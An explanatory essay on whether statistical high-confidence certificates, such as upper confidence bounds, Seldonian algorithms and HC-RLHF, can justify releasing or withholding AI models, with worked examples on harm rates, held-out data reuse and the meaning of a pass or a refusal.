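# Can statistical high-confidence guarantees support decisions to deploy or withhold AI systems?

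## Release decisions, held-out tests and the argument from certificate to release

After training an AI model, a developer makes a release decision, which is whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, retrain it or withhold it. The decision matters most for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because very many people can put them to almost any use. The developer cannot observe that use in advance, so it has to decide from a finite number of tests.

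Before a launch, a laboratory usually assembles prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, scores the model's responses, compares the scores with those of earlier models or with a fixed threshold, and publishes the outcome as evidence that the model is safe enough (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). A safety case, which is more demanding, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing this format from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where it informs decisions to build, license or deploy. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

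A statistical certificate can be one kind of evidence for releasing an AI system. It states that a specified harm stays below a specified limit, and it comes from a method with a known bound on how often it errs. How far a release decision can rely on the certificate depends partly on the mathematics and partly on assumptions that the mathematics does not cover.

### Held-out data and the upper confidence bound

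Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The harm rate is the share of conversations that contain such advice, and the developer will tolerate at most 1%. The developer draws 299 requests at random from a large pool of real ones, lets the chatbot answer each in a separate conversation, and asks a doctor to grade the answers. The doctor finds no dangerous advice.

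If the true harm rate were exactly 1%, all 299 conversations would turn out harmless with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. At any higher harm rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The developer can therefore certify a harm rate of at most 1%, using a method that would pass a model above that limit less than 5% of the time. The 1% is an upper confidence bound, which is a number computed from a sample that lies at or above the true value with at least a chosen probability, called the confidence level (here 95%). A single dangerous answer among the 299 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the chatbot would have failed the test.

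Multiplying 0.99 by itself 299 times is valid only if the conversations are independent draws from one distribution. They must all come from the same population of requests, and for a given harm rate, the outcome of one must not help predict another's. Test suites often break the second condition because their writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one paraphrase well will probably handle the next. Kaur applies the standard correction for clustered samples. If prompts come in families of size m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, n prompts carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 299 conversations are equivalent to about 88 independent ones.

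The developer also has to count in the right unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card, or public test report, for its AI model Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter. Similarly, a skilled tester who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the previous reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

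The remaining condition is that the developer keeps the test data apart from training and from the choice between models, and uses these "held-out" data only for the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that when the model is independent of the held-out set, its score there is a valid estimate of its true performance, and a confidence interval can be calculated from it. The estimate can fail if an analyst uses the held-out set even once to help choose the model's attributes. In the paper's simulation, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both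 sets, and built a classifier from the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training data. Its accuracy on the held-out set was above 63%, because that set had helped to pick the attributes.

Even when test questions are kept secret, a model and its test set stop being independent once developers choose models based on test scores, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. However, they also cite an analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, which found little severe overfitting from repeated use of the same test data. A common explanation is that developers react mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the test set.

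That explanation weakens when a test reports many criteria at once, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. For a fixed number of criteria, the size of test set that Allouah and Duchi require grows with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. Once the number of criteria is on the order of that logarithm, the required size grows much faster, with the square root of the number of models. They also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and building a final entry from the feedback. When the feedback showed results task by task, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback showed only new overall records. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But safety evaluations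 of large models do report many criteria, so the good record of single-score contests is weak reassurance. For a stated error rate of 5% to hold, the developer needs a sample that played no part in choosing the model.

### The confidence parameter and the harm limit

A certificate of "at most 1% harm, with 95% confidence" contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. The 1% is the harm limit, the amount of harm that the developer tolerates in the model. The 95% comes from the confidence parameter δ, here 5%, which is the largest accepted probability that the procedure passes a model that breaks the limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, a method for attaching guarantees to already trained models, give each number its own symbol:

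Pr(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the tolerated risk, and the user fixes both α and δ in advance. The probability on the left is over the random draw of the test data, not over the model's behavior from one conversation to the next.

A model exactly at the 1% limit would give dangerous advice about 10,000 times in a million conversations. If the developer lowered δ from 5% to 0.1%, the test would need 688 clean conversations instead of 299, but the certificate would still permit the same rate of harm. For a given number of clean conversations, higher confidence requires a looser limit. From the same 299, a developer could have certified a harm rate of at most 0.77% with 90% confidence, or at most 1.5% with 99% confidence, provided it had chosen the confidence level beforehand.

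Nuclear engineers avoid confusing the two numbers by always quoting both. Their "95/95" standard requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes fall below the worst one observed. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a paper on simulated reactor accidents, derives a minimum of 59 simulation runs to meet this standard, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The calculation is the same as in the chatbot example, with 5% in place of 1%.

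Writing on machine learning is less careful, and "probability of harm" can mean either δ or the harm limit. *AI Safety*, a web page by University of Massachusetts researchers, says the user chooses the maximum probability that an algorithm produces undesirable behaviour, which is δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives as a typical constraint a probability of causing harm of at most 5%, which is the harm limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the chance that a given model does harm from the chance that a learning algorithm produces a harmful model. The first is a property of the model, whatever data anyone has collected. δ limits only the second, which is a property of the algorithm.

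The confidence level also describes the method, not any single result. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, cite the definition by Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory, under which a 95% procedure captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Once the sample is in, the chatbot's harm rate either is at most 1% or is not. On Neyman's account, the user decides to act as if the bound were true, without coming to believe it, and accepts a known rate of error over many such decisions. Even that rate holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, a condition stressed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings.

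Some training procedures incorporate such a test and return either a certified model or no model. Thomas and colleagues call them Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies δ and a constraint function g, which is zero or below for acceptable behaviour and above zero for a violation. In the chatbot example, g is the harm rate minus 1%. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning a model with g above zero to at most δ, and it returns "No Solution Found" when the data do not support a model with enough confidence. The guarantee is probabilistic because, as UMass explains, an algorithm that had to be certain of never doing harm could never act. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models of 1.5 to 3 billion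 parameters, which are very small by frontier standards. A developer could treat a certificate as evidence for releasing a model and "No Solution Found" as evidence for holding back.

### Six premises between a certificate and a release

A certificate covers one measured quantity, on one population of inputs, at one limit and one confidence level, but a release affects everyone who uses the model and other people too. Justifying a release from a certificate requires six premises, all of which must hold. If any one of them is not established, the certificate does not support the release, though this does not show that the model is dangerous.

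1. The bound is valid, and the developer did not reuse the held-out data. Otherwise the stated error rate has no basis, as with the classifier that seemed to predict coin tosses.

2. The certified limit is low enough for the harm in question. A developer might accept one rude answer in a hundred conversations, but not one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon.

3. The test distribution represents deployment. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) presents a guarantee of the same type whose only requirement is that the data used to set the bound and the data met later come from the same distribution. Without some assumption that links the two, Kaur notes, a clean result puts no ceiling at all on harm in deployment, because the harm could lie entirely among inputs that the test almost never samples and users send all the time.

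4. The limit still holds when users choose inputs in order to cause failures. A harm rate is an average over a population of requests, and a person who rewords a forbidden request until the model complies is not drawing from that population at random.

5. The constraint measures the harm that matters. The bound applies to whatever the grader counts, so a stricter grader can raise the harm rate of an unchanged model, and behaviour that nobody thought to define stays outside the guarantee, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework.

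6. A pass justifies release, and a refusal leaves an acceptable alternative. Release has to be worth the harm that the certificate still permits, and "No Solution Found" is useful only if the developer has something to fall back on. Chittepu and colleagues assume that returning no model is safe and leave the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model.

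## Training that certifies a constraint or returns no model

A Seldonian algorithm, which returns either a model or "No Solution Found", has to satisfy one condition:

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is all the data the procedure receives, alg(D) is whatever it returns, and g is the constraint function, which is above zero when the constraint is violated. Only D is random. If a developer ran the whole procedure on each of a thousand fresh datasets with δ at 5%, it should expect at most about 50 runs to return a violating model.

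The condition has to cover the output of the whole search. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) therefore reject a rule that lets the procedure return any model the data show to be safe with confidence 1 − δ. Under that rule, each violating model has up to a δ chance of looking safe, and a procedure that searches through many models will tend to find one that looks safe by chance. With 20 models and δ at 5%, the chance of returning a violating model can be as high as 100%.

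### From data to a model or a refusal

Many algorithms could satisfy this condition. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, the candidate data and the safety data.
2. Train one candidate model on the candidate data, under a constraint stricter than the real one.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on g for this candidate from the safety data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

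The stricter constraint in step 2 exists because a candidate that barely meets the limit will usually fail the test. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, an online tutorial, first has the training procedure predict the outcome of the safety test from the candidate data and consider only models that it expects to pass. Such predictions tend to be overconfident, since training favours models that happen to look good on the data it uses. The tutorial therefore doubles the margin of error during training, which it frankly calls "a hack":

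Training: average + 2 × t × s/√m ≤ 0

Safety test: average + t × s/√m ≤ 0

The average and the standard deviation s are calculated from individual measurements of g, using the candidate data in the first line and the safety data in the second. In both lines, m is the number of safety examples and t is a multiplier that depends on δ (about 1.645 when δ is 5% and m is large).

Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm that never returns a model is Seldonian, because returning no model counts as satisfying the constraint. The guarantee alone therefore does not make an algorithm useful. A designer also wants it to return good models from a realistic amount of data.

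### Why a violating model passes with probability at most δ

Call the candidate c and the upper bound U.

1. The procedure fails only if it returns c although g(c) is above zero.
2. It returns c only if U is at most zero.
3. In every failure, then, U ≤ 0 < g(c), which means that the upper bound lies below the true value.
4. For any fixed model, a valid upper confidence bound lies below the true value with probability at most δ.
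5. The candidate depends on the candidate data, but the safety data are independent of it. Whichever candidate training has produced, the safety data are a fresh sample for testing it, and step 4 applies. Since the probability of failure is at most δ for each possible candidate, it is also at most δ on average over all of them.

In symbols:

Pr(g(alg(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(c) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(g(c) > U) ≤ δ

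The proof makes no assumption about how training works. The candidate can be a straight line or a neural network of any size, and the training code can contain bugs. Even someone who deliberately trained a violating model would get it through the test with probability at most δ, provided they had no access to the safety data. This makes the method attractive for large models, because no theory predicts what such a model will do after training. The proof also doesn't rely on the stricter constraint in step 2, which affects only how often the procedure returns no model.

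The proof holds only if the safety data stay out of training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, give up this separation. In their system, a classifier judges whether an action, such as a chatbot's reply, is safe, and a set of labelled test examples is used to measure the classifier's reliability. The same examples also help to train the classifier, so after the first pass it has, in their words, "seen the answer sheet". To compensate, they use a deliberately high estimate of the risk, counting a test example as misjudged if any output within a certain distance of the classifier's actual output would have been a misjudgement. Their theorem holds if this distance is large enough, which depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input and how well the test examples cover the inputs. A developer would find both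 hard to verify for a large network. Setting data aside leaves less for training but avoids these assumptions.

### Three ways to compute the bound

Step 4 of the proof relies on a valid upper bound, and developers can choose from several. Suppose the chatbot developer now has 4,000 held-out prompts. The model answers each prompt once, and a grader marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The limit is 1%, and δ is 5%.

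The safety test above uses Student's t bound, which is exact only if the average of the measurements follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). This assumption is usually a good approximation for large samples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent measurements that lie between two known values a and b:

U = average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Harmful answers count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, so b − a is 1. With 4,000 prompts the margin is √(2.996/8,000), or 1.94 percentage points.

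The exact binomial bound works only for yes-or-no outcomes. It extends the calculation for 299 clean conversations to samples with some harmful answers. If k of the 4,000 answers are harmful, the bound is the harm rate at which the chance of getting k or fewer harmful answers is 5%.

| Bound | Value after 0 harmful answers | Value after 20 harmful answers | Most harmful answers that still pass | Chance of passing a model just above 1% |
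|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0% | 0.68% | 30 | about 6.1% |
| Exact binomial | 0.07% | 0.73% | 29 | about 4.2% |
| Hoeffding | 1.94% | 2.44% | none | 0% |

Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify the 1% limit with this sample, because the margin alone is almost twice the limit. Even if none of the answers were harmful, the developer would need 14,979 prompts, compared with 299 for the exact bound. The margin is so wide because the inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, in which half of the answers are harmful. Harm at a rate of 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 0.5, but Hoeffding's formula does not account for this lower variability.

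The Student's t bound is close to the exact bound but slightly too lenient. It passes a sample with 30 harmful answers, and a model slightly above the limit produces 30 or fewer about 6.1% of the time, more than the promised 5%. The error grows when harmful answers are scarce. If a sample contains none, the standard deviation is zero, so the bound is also zero, however few prompts the developer used. With 50 prompts, a model just above the 1% limit would produce no harmful answers about 60% of the time, and the t bound would certify it in each of those cases. For yes-or-no harms, a developer has no reason to prefer the t bound to the exact bound.

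The exact bound also shows why training should aim well below the limit. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% passes the test about 98% of the time. A model at 0.75% also satisfies the constraint but passes slightly less than half the time. A model at 1.5% would pass fewer than once in 100,000 attempts. The error probability comes close to δ only for models just over the limit.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its bound rests on reasonable but false assumptions, as Student's t does. They defend such algorithms as practical because strictly valid bounds can require too much data, and they note that medical research also relies on the t-test. But they say a designer should not turn a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one simply by assuming that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true for real problems.

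### Predicting grades and dosing insulin

In the first experiments, reported in a 2017 preprint and the 2019 article, Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their grade averages over the first three semesters at university. They defined unfairness as a difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, and required roughly 95% confidence that this difference was at most 0.05 grade points. The procedure used 20% of the data to choose a candidate and 80% to test it. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the difference within the limit.

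More data would not necessarily have fixed the standard methods, so a developer who wants a particular property has to specify it explicitly. Thomas and colleagues simulated a hiring problem with applicants from two groups and fitted an ordinary regression line to predict their aptitude. The line overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 points, on a scale that ran roughly from −3 to 3. They then calculated the line that an infinite amount of data would give and found the same gap, because regression looks for the most accurate line, which here was not the fairest one.

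In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness over 250 trials, with different amounts of data. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one of the definitions. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers reliably enforced all five, and they lost little accuracy. With small datasets, they often returned no solution.

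The insulin experiment is closer to a release decision, because a treatment was already in use. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before meals, and a formula determines the dose. Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to simulate days of treatment under an initial formula, then used an algorithm to search for a better one. The constraint was that the new formula must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, which can cause coma or death. A standard algorithm often proposed formulas that increased it, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the initial formula until it had enough evidence for a change, which required one to five months of data.

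If a procedure produces no failures in 200 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, so this is fairly strong evidence that the guarantee holds in the simulator. The experiment also used refusal, which did little harm because the patient could continue with the existing treatment. Thomas and colleagues presented both applications as proofs of principle and did not recommend using the resulting formulas on patients. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists several later extensions of the approach, including computer-checked proofs of the guarantees and training on data that an attacker has partly corrupted.

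### HC-RLHF, a Seldonian algorithm for language models

In June 2025 Chittepu and colleagues applied the design to chatbots with a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most common way of adapting a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier variant that collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harm.

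These judgements train two models. The reward model scores how helpful a response is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. Both learn from comparisons through the same formula:

Pr(A ranks above B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the cost model, the higher-ranked response is the more harmful one. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons do not determine which score counts as zero. Safe RLHF adds a training term that pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave this term out, which makes a cost limit of zero harder to interpret as a boundary between harmless and harmful.

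The language model then learns to maximise the average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Safe RLHF adds the constraint that the average cost must not exceed a threshold τ. HC-RLHF makes the constraint stricter:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K, the pessimistic margin, has two parts. One allows for the small batch of responses used at each training step, and the other for the size of the safety dataset. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first part by 4 and the second by 2, because these values gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. During training, an adjustable weight on the constraint rises while the model violates it and falls while the model meets it.

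After training, the model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes a Student's t bound on the average cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is at most τ. In the experiments, δ was 10% and the safety dataset contained 4,000 prompts.

The training margin is much larger than the margin in the final test. With 4,000 prompts and δ at 10%, the test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the average cost. K, which sets the training margin, is about 1 if the batch is the 32 responses that one processor handled at a time, and about 0.5 if it is the 128 responses from all four processors. A model that fully meets the training constraint therefore has at least 20 times the margin that the test requires.

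Chittepu and colleagues prove the guarantee with the argument given above, assuming that the cost measurements follow a normal distribution. Thomas, an author of both papers, and his 2019 colleagues had warned against this step, and by the 2019 standard HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian. With 4,000 scores the approximation is probably good, unless a few responses have extremely high costs. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would need a fixed range for the cost scores. If the scores could vary by 40 points, for example, the margin would be about 0.7 points. That may be acceptable for an average cost, although Hoeffding's margin was unusable for a 1% harm rate. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the safety dataset.

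### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF to train three open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, and compared it with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. When both methods' responses were safe according to the cost model, HC-RLHF's response scored higher on the reward model in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

The same reward and cost models had guided the training, so their scores were not an independent test. Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to compare responses to 100 new prompts. For LLaMA, it rated HC-RLHF as more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF as more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so the comparison favours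 HC-RLHF but is not conclusive.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested whether the guarantee held. They ran HC-RLHF 30 times with the smallest model, setting τ to 0 and δ to 10%, each time on 1,000 training examples drawn with replacement from their data. They then measured each returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset. None of the 30 models violated the constraint.

Zero failures in 30 trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, barely under the promised 10%. A procedure that failed 5% of the time would still have no failures in 30 trials about one time in five. The 9.5% bound assumes that the trials are independent, although all 30 datasets came from the same pool of examples.

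All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the algorithm returned a model every time and would have returned the same models without the test. The experiment is therefore evidence that pessimistic training produces models with a low average cost, but not that the test would catch models that violate the constraint. To check that, researchers would need candidates that violate it, for example ones trained without the pessimistic margin, and would count how many the test stopped.

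Chittepu and colleagues also compared the two methods at five thresholds (lower is stricter), using LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety prompts.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the threshold | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF met the threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each entry comes from a single training run, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run cannot establish a failure rate. The safety test cannot improve a model, so the difference at −9 and −12 must come from the training. If the same test had been added to Safe RLHF, it would probably have returned "No Solution Found" at the two strictest thresholds. That would also have been useful, because Safe RLHF gives no warning when it misses its target.

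The mathematics of HC-RLHF does not depend on model size, so a frontier developer could in principle use the method. However, the experiments cover only small models and an average score, and they do not test the refusal mechanism.

### Constraints on more than the average

A model can satisfy a constraint on average harm and still produce some extremely harmful responses. Suppose 99% of its responses have a harm score of −1 and the remaining 1% have a score of 50. The average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of zero despite the severity of that 1%. Much of the 2026 work on language models is an attempt to replace the average with a better constraint.

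Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Their method, RAD, aims for a model whose costs are lower than a reference model's at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile. A developer can give more weight to the highest quantiles, where the worst responses are. In their experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data.

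RAD's training constraint is weaker than its aim. It adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a minimum. Quantiles where the new model is worse do not reduce the total, so a model could meet the constraint by improving greatly on ordinary responses while getting worse in the extreme tail. The paper notes that this measure does not certify that one distribution is better at every quantile. RAD changes the goal of training, and a developer who wanted a certificate would still have to test the trained model on held-out data.

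Other papers change the constraint. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a separate constraint for each training example, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which limit the probability of crossing a threshold. That probability is closer to the harm rate in the chatbot example than an average cost is.

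*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a language model answers a given prompt harmfully. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of a word, so a program can calculate the exact probability of any particular reply. One of the paper's algorithms finds a lower bound by searching a tree of possible replies, starting with the most promising branches. A high lower bound proves that the model is unsafe on that prompt, but a low one doesn't prove that it is safe, because the search may have missed harmful replies. Neither result applies to other prompts.

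### Adjusting a system until it meets a risk limit

A developer can also leave the trained model as it is and adjust the system around it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for instance, trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response, without changing the model's parameters. Two other methods of this kind have statistical guarantees.

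The older one concerns the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer puts before every user's message. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) start with a list of candidate prompts and use held-out data to compute an upper bound on the risk of each. The method returns only the prompts whose bound is below the limit, and the developer can then pick the most helpful of them. If no prompt qualifies, it returns none. The guarantee has to hold for all returned prompts at once, because each additional candidate is another chance for an unsafe prompt to pass by luck. A simple way to ensure this is to divide δ by the number of candidates.

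In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 prompts on 3,500 queries with an 11-billion-parameter model. They required that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score violated this requirement on new data, while the most helpful of the certified prompts met it. The requirement doesn't limit how toxic the remaining 7.5% of responses can be.

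Another of their experiments, on writing computer code, compared two ways of computing the bound. Over 100 trials with 500 programming problems each, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality, was tighter than the original and stayed close to the error rate on new problems. A bound can therefore be tighter than Hoeffding's and still be valid for data of unknown distribution.

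*Conformal Policy Control*, from March 2026, combines a safe model, whose risk the developer already knows to be acceptable, with an optimised model that performs better but has unknown risk. The method caps the combined system's probability of giving each answer at β times the safe model's probability. If β is 5, and the optimised model gives an answer with probability 30% while the safe model gives it with probability 1%, the method reduces the 30% to 5%, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Raising β lets the combined system behave less like the safe model and more like the optimised one.

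The method chooses β using past outputs of the safe model, labeled by whether they broke the constraint. It estimates the combined system's risk before anyone has used it by giving more weight to outputs that the system would produce more often. It starts with the smallest β and raises it until the estimate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, would exceed the limit α. If even the smallest β is too risky, the system falls back on the safe model, whereas a Seldonian algorithm would return "No Solution Found".

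The guarantee is also of a different kind:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one past example were replaced by another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 5.95%.

This formula has no δ because it limits the average risk over all the datasets the developer might have drawn. Suppose half of these datasets would lead to a system with a harm rate of 0.5%, and the other half to one with a rate of 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the procedure satisfies an expected-risk limit of 1%, but it produces a system above that limit half the time. A Seldonian algorithm with δ set to 5% could do so at most 5% of the time. The Seldonian guarantee is more informative for a developer who makes one release from one dataset.

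A high-confidence guarantee can also make a system less useful than a limit on the expected error would. *Conformal Policy Control* reports an experiment that filtered doubtful claims out of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. It used a related method that limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. This method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, which provides a high-confidence guarantee, and often kept many more.

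The experiment that applied the full method to a language model was much smaller. A model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose to over 80%. With control, the share followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits are far above the 1% in the chatbot example. The exact weights in the theorem require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations, to which the proof does not strictly apply.

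A frontier developer could use its previous release as the safe model. But the method assumes that this model's risk is at most α, and the developer would first have to establish that with a held-out test of its own.

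## What a pass and a refusal each tell the decision-maker

When a model passes the safety test, the person deciding on its release wants to know how likely this model is to break the limit. The confidence parameter δ does not give that probability, because it covers all runs of the procedure, including those that return no model. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses the same kind of test to decide whether an updated model should replace the current one, and describes its guarantee as "not a bound conditional on an upgrade being released".

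### Violators among the models that pass

Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 candidates and tests each one once, on fresh data, with δ at 5%. Of these, 900 sit just over the limit and pass 5% of the time. The other 100 are within the limit and pass 60% of the time. On average, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Within the limit | 60 | 40 | 100 |
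| All candidates | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The guarantee holds, because only 45 of the 1,000 runs (4.5%) return a violating model. But only 105 models passed, and 45 of those, or about 43%, are violators. The general formula is:

Pr(violation, given a pass) = v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Here v is the share of candidates that violate the constraint, a is the chance that a violator passes, and b is the chance that an acceptable model passes. If half the candidates were violators instead of 90%, the share of passing models that violate the constraint would fall from 43% to 7.7%. If all the candidates were violators, every model that passed would be a violator, and the guarantee would still hold.

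The parameter δ limits only a. A developer can calculate b for any given harm rate, but v depends on how often its training goes wrong, which few developers know. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that retraining a model with only the random seed changed can alter its behaviour, and that no one records how often such retraining fails. It proposes "recipe cards" that would report this failure rate, which a developer needs in order to turn a pass into a probability.

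The 43% is less alarming because the violators in the example are only just over the limit. In the test with 4,000 prompts and a 1% limit, a model with a harm rate of 1.1% passes about 1% of the time. If the 900 violators had harm rates of 1.5%, passes would be extremely rare, and the laboratory should expect none of them to pass. A pass is therefore strong evidence against a large violation but weak evidence against a small one.

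Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, directly measured the share of violators among passes in a study of rules for choosing which customers receive text messages. One of the methods they compared used 75% of the data to pick a rule and 25% to test it. With the permitted error at 10% and at most 500 observations, up to 44% of the new rules it returned were violators. They attribute this to approximate bounds, which are unreliable in small samples. An exact bound would have helped but would not have guaranteed a share below 10%.

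### What a refusal means

A refusal has two possible causes. The candidate may violate the constraint, or it may be acceptable but the data were insufficient to show it. "No Solution Found" is the output in both cases. The second cause is common for models that are only moderately better than the limit, as the exact bound shows for 4,000 prompts, a 1% limit and δ at 5%:

| True harm rate | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
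|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal | 2% | 13% | 38% | 66% | 86% |

All five models are acceptable. With 40,000 prompts, the model at 0.9% would pass nearly two-thirds of the time.

Sometimes a refusal is certain before the test begins. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and required that a new network be at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the old one on any digit. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit. The test kept the old network in all five runs, although the proposed replacements were slightly more accurate on average. At an error level of 5%, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is about 41 points for a sample that small, so a replacement would have had to be 38 points more accurate on every digit. The old network was right about 95% of the time, so even a perfect replacement would have failed. A developer can do this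 calculation in advance and avoid running a test that no replacement can pass.

Even an algorithm that always refuses is Seldonian, so anyone judging a safety test should ask how often it passes models known to be acceptable.

The test data contain more information than the verdict. If 32 of the 4,000 answers were harmful, the observed rate is 0.8% and the upper confidence bound is 1.07%, so more data might well produce a pass. If 120 were harmful, the lower confidence bound is about 2.6%, and more data will not help.

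Releasing a refused model because the data do not prove it harmful would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues simulated this rule for a model that narrowly violated one of its 32 requirements. With 512 examples per requirement, the rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a test that required evidence of acceptability. The rule also becomes easier to satisfy as the data get worse, because harm becomes harder to prove.

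### When returning no model is safe

The guarantee counts every refusal as safe. Whether that is true depends on what happens next.

In the insulin experiment it was true by construction, because the patient's existing formula was being compared with itself. Thomas and colleagues say their framework suits problems like this, where the algorithm is meant to improve on a mechanism already in place. They add that the framework may be unworkable in some applications where a decision has to be made anyway.

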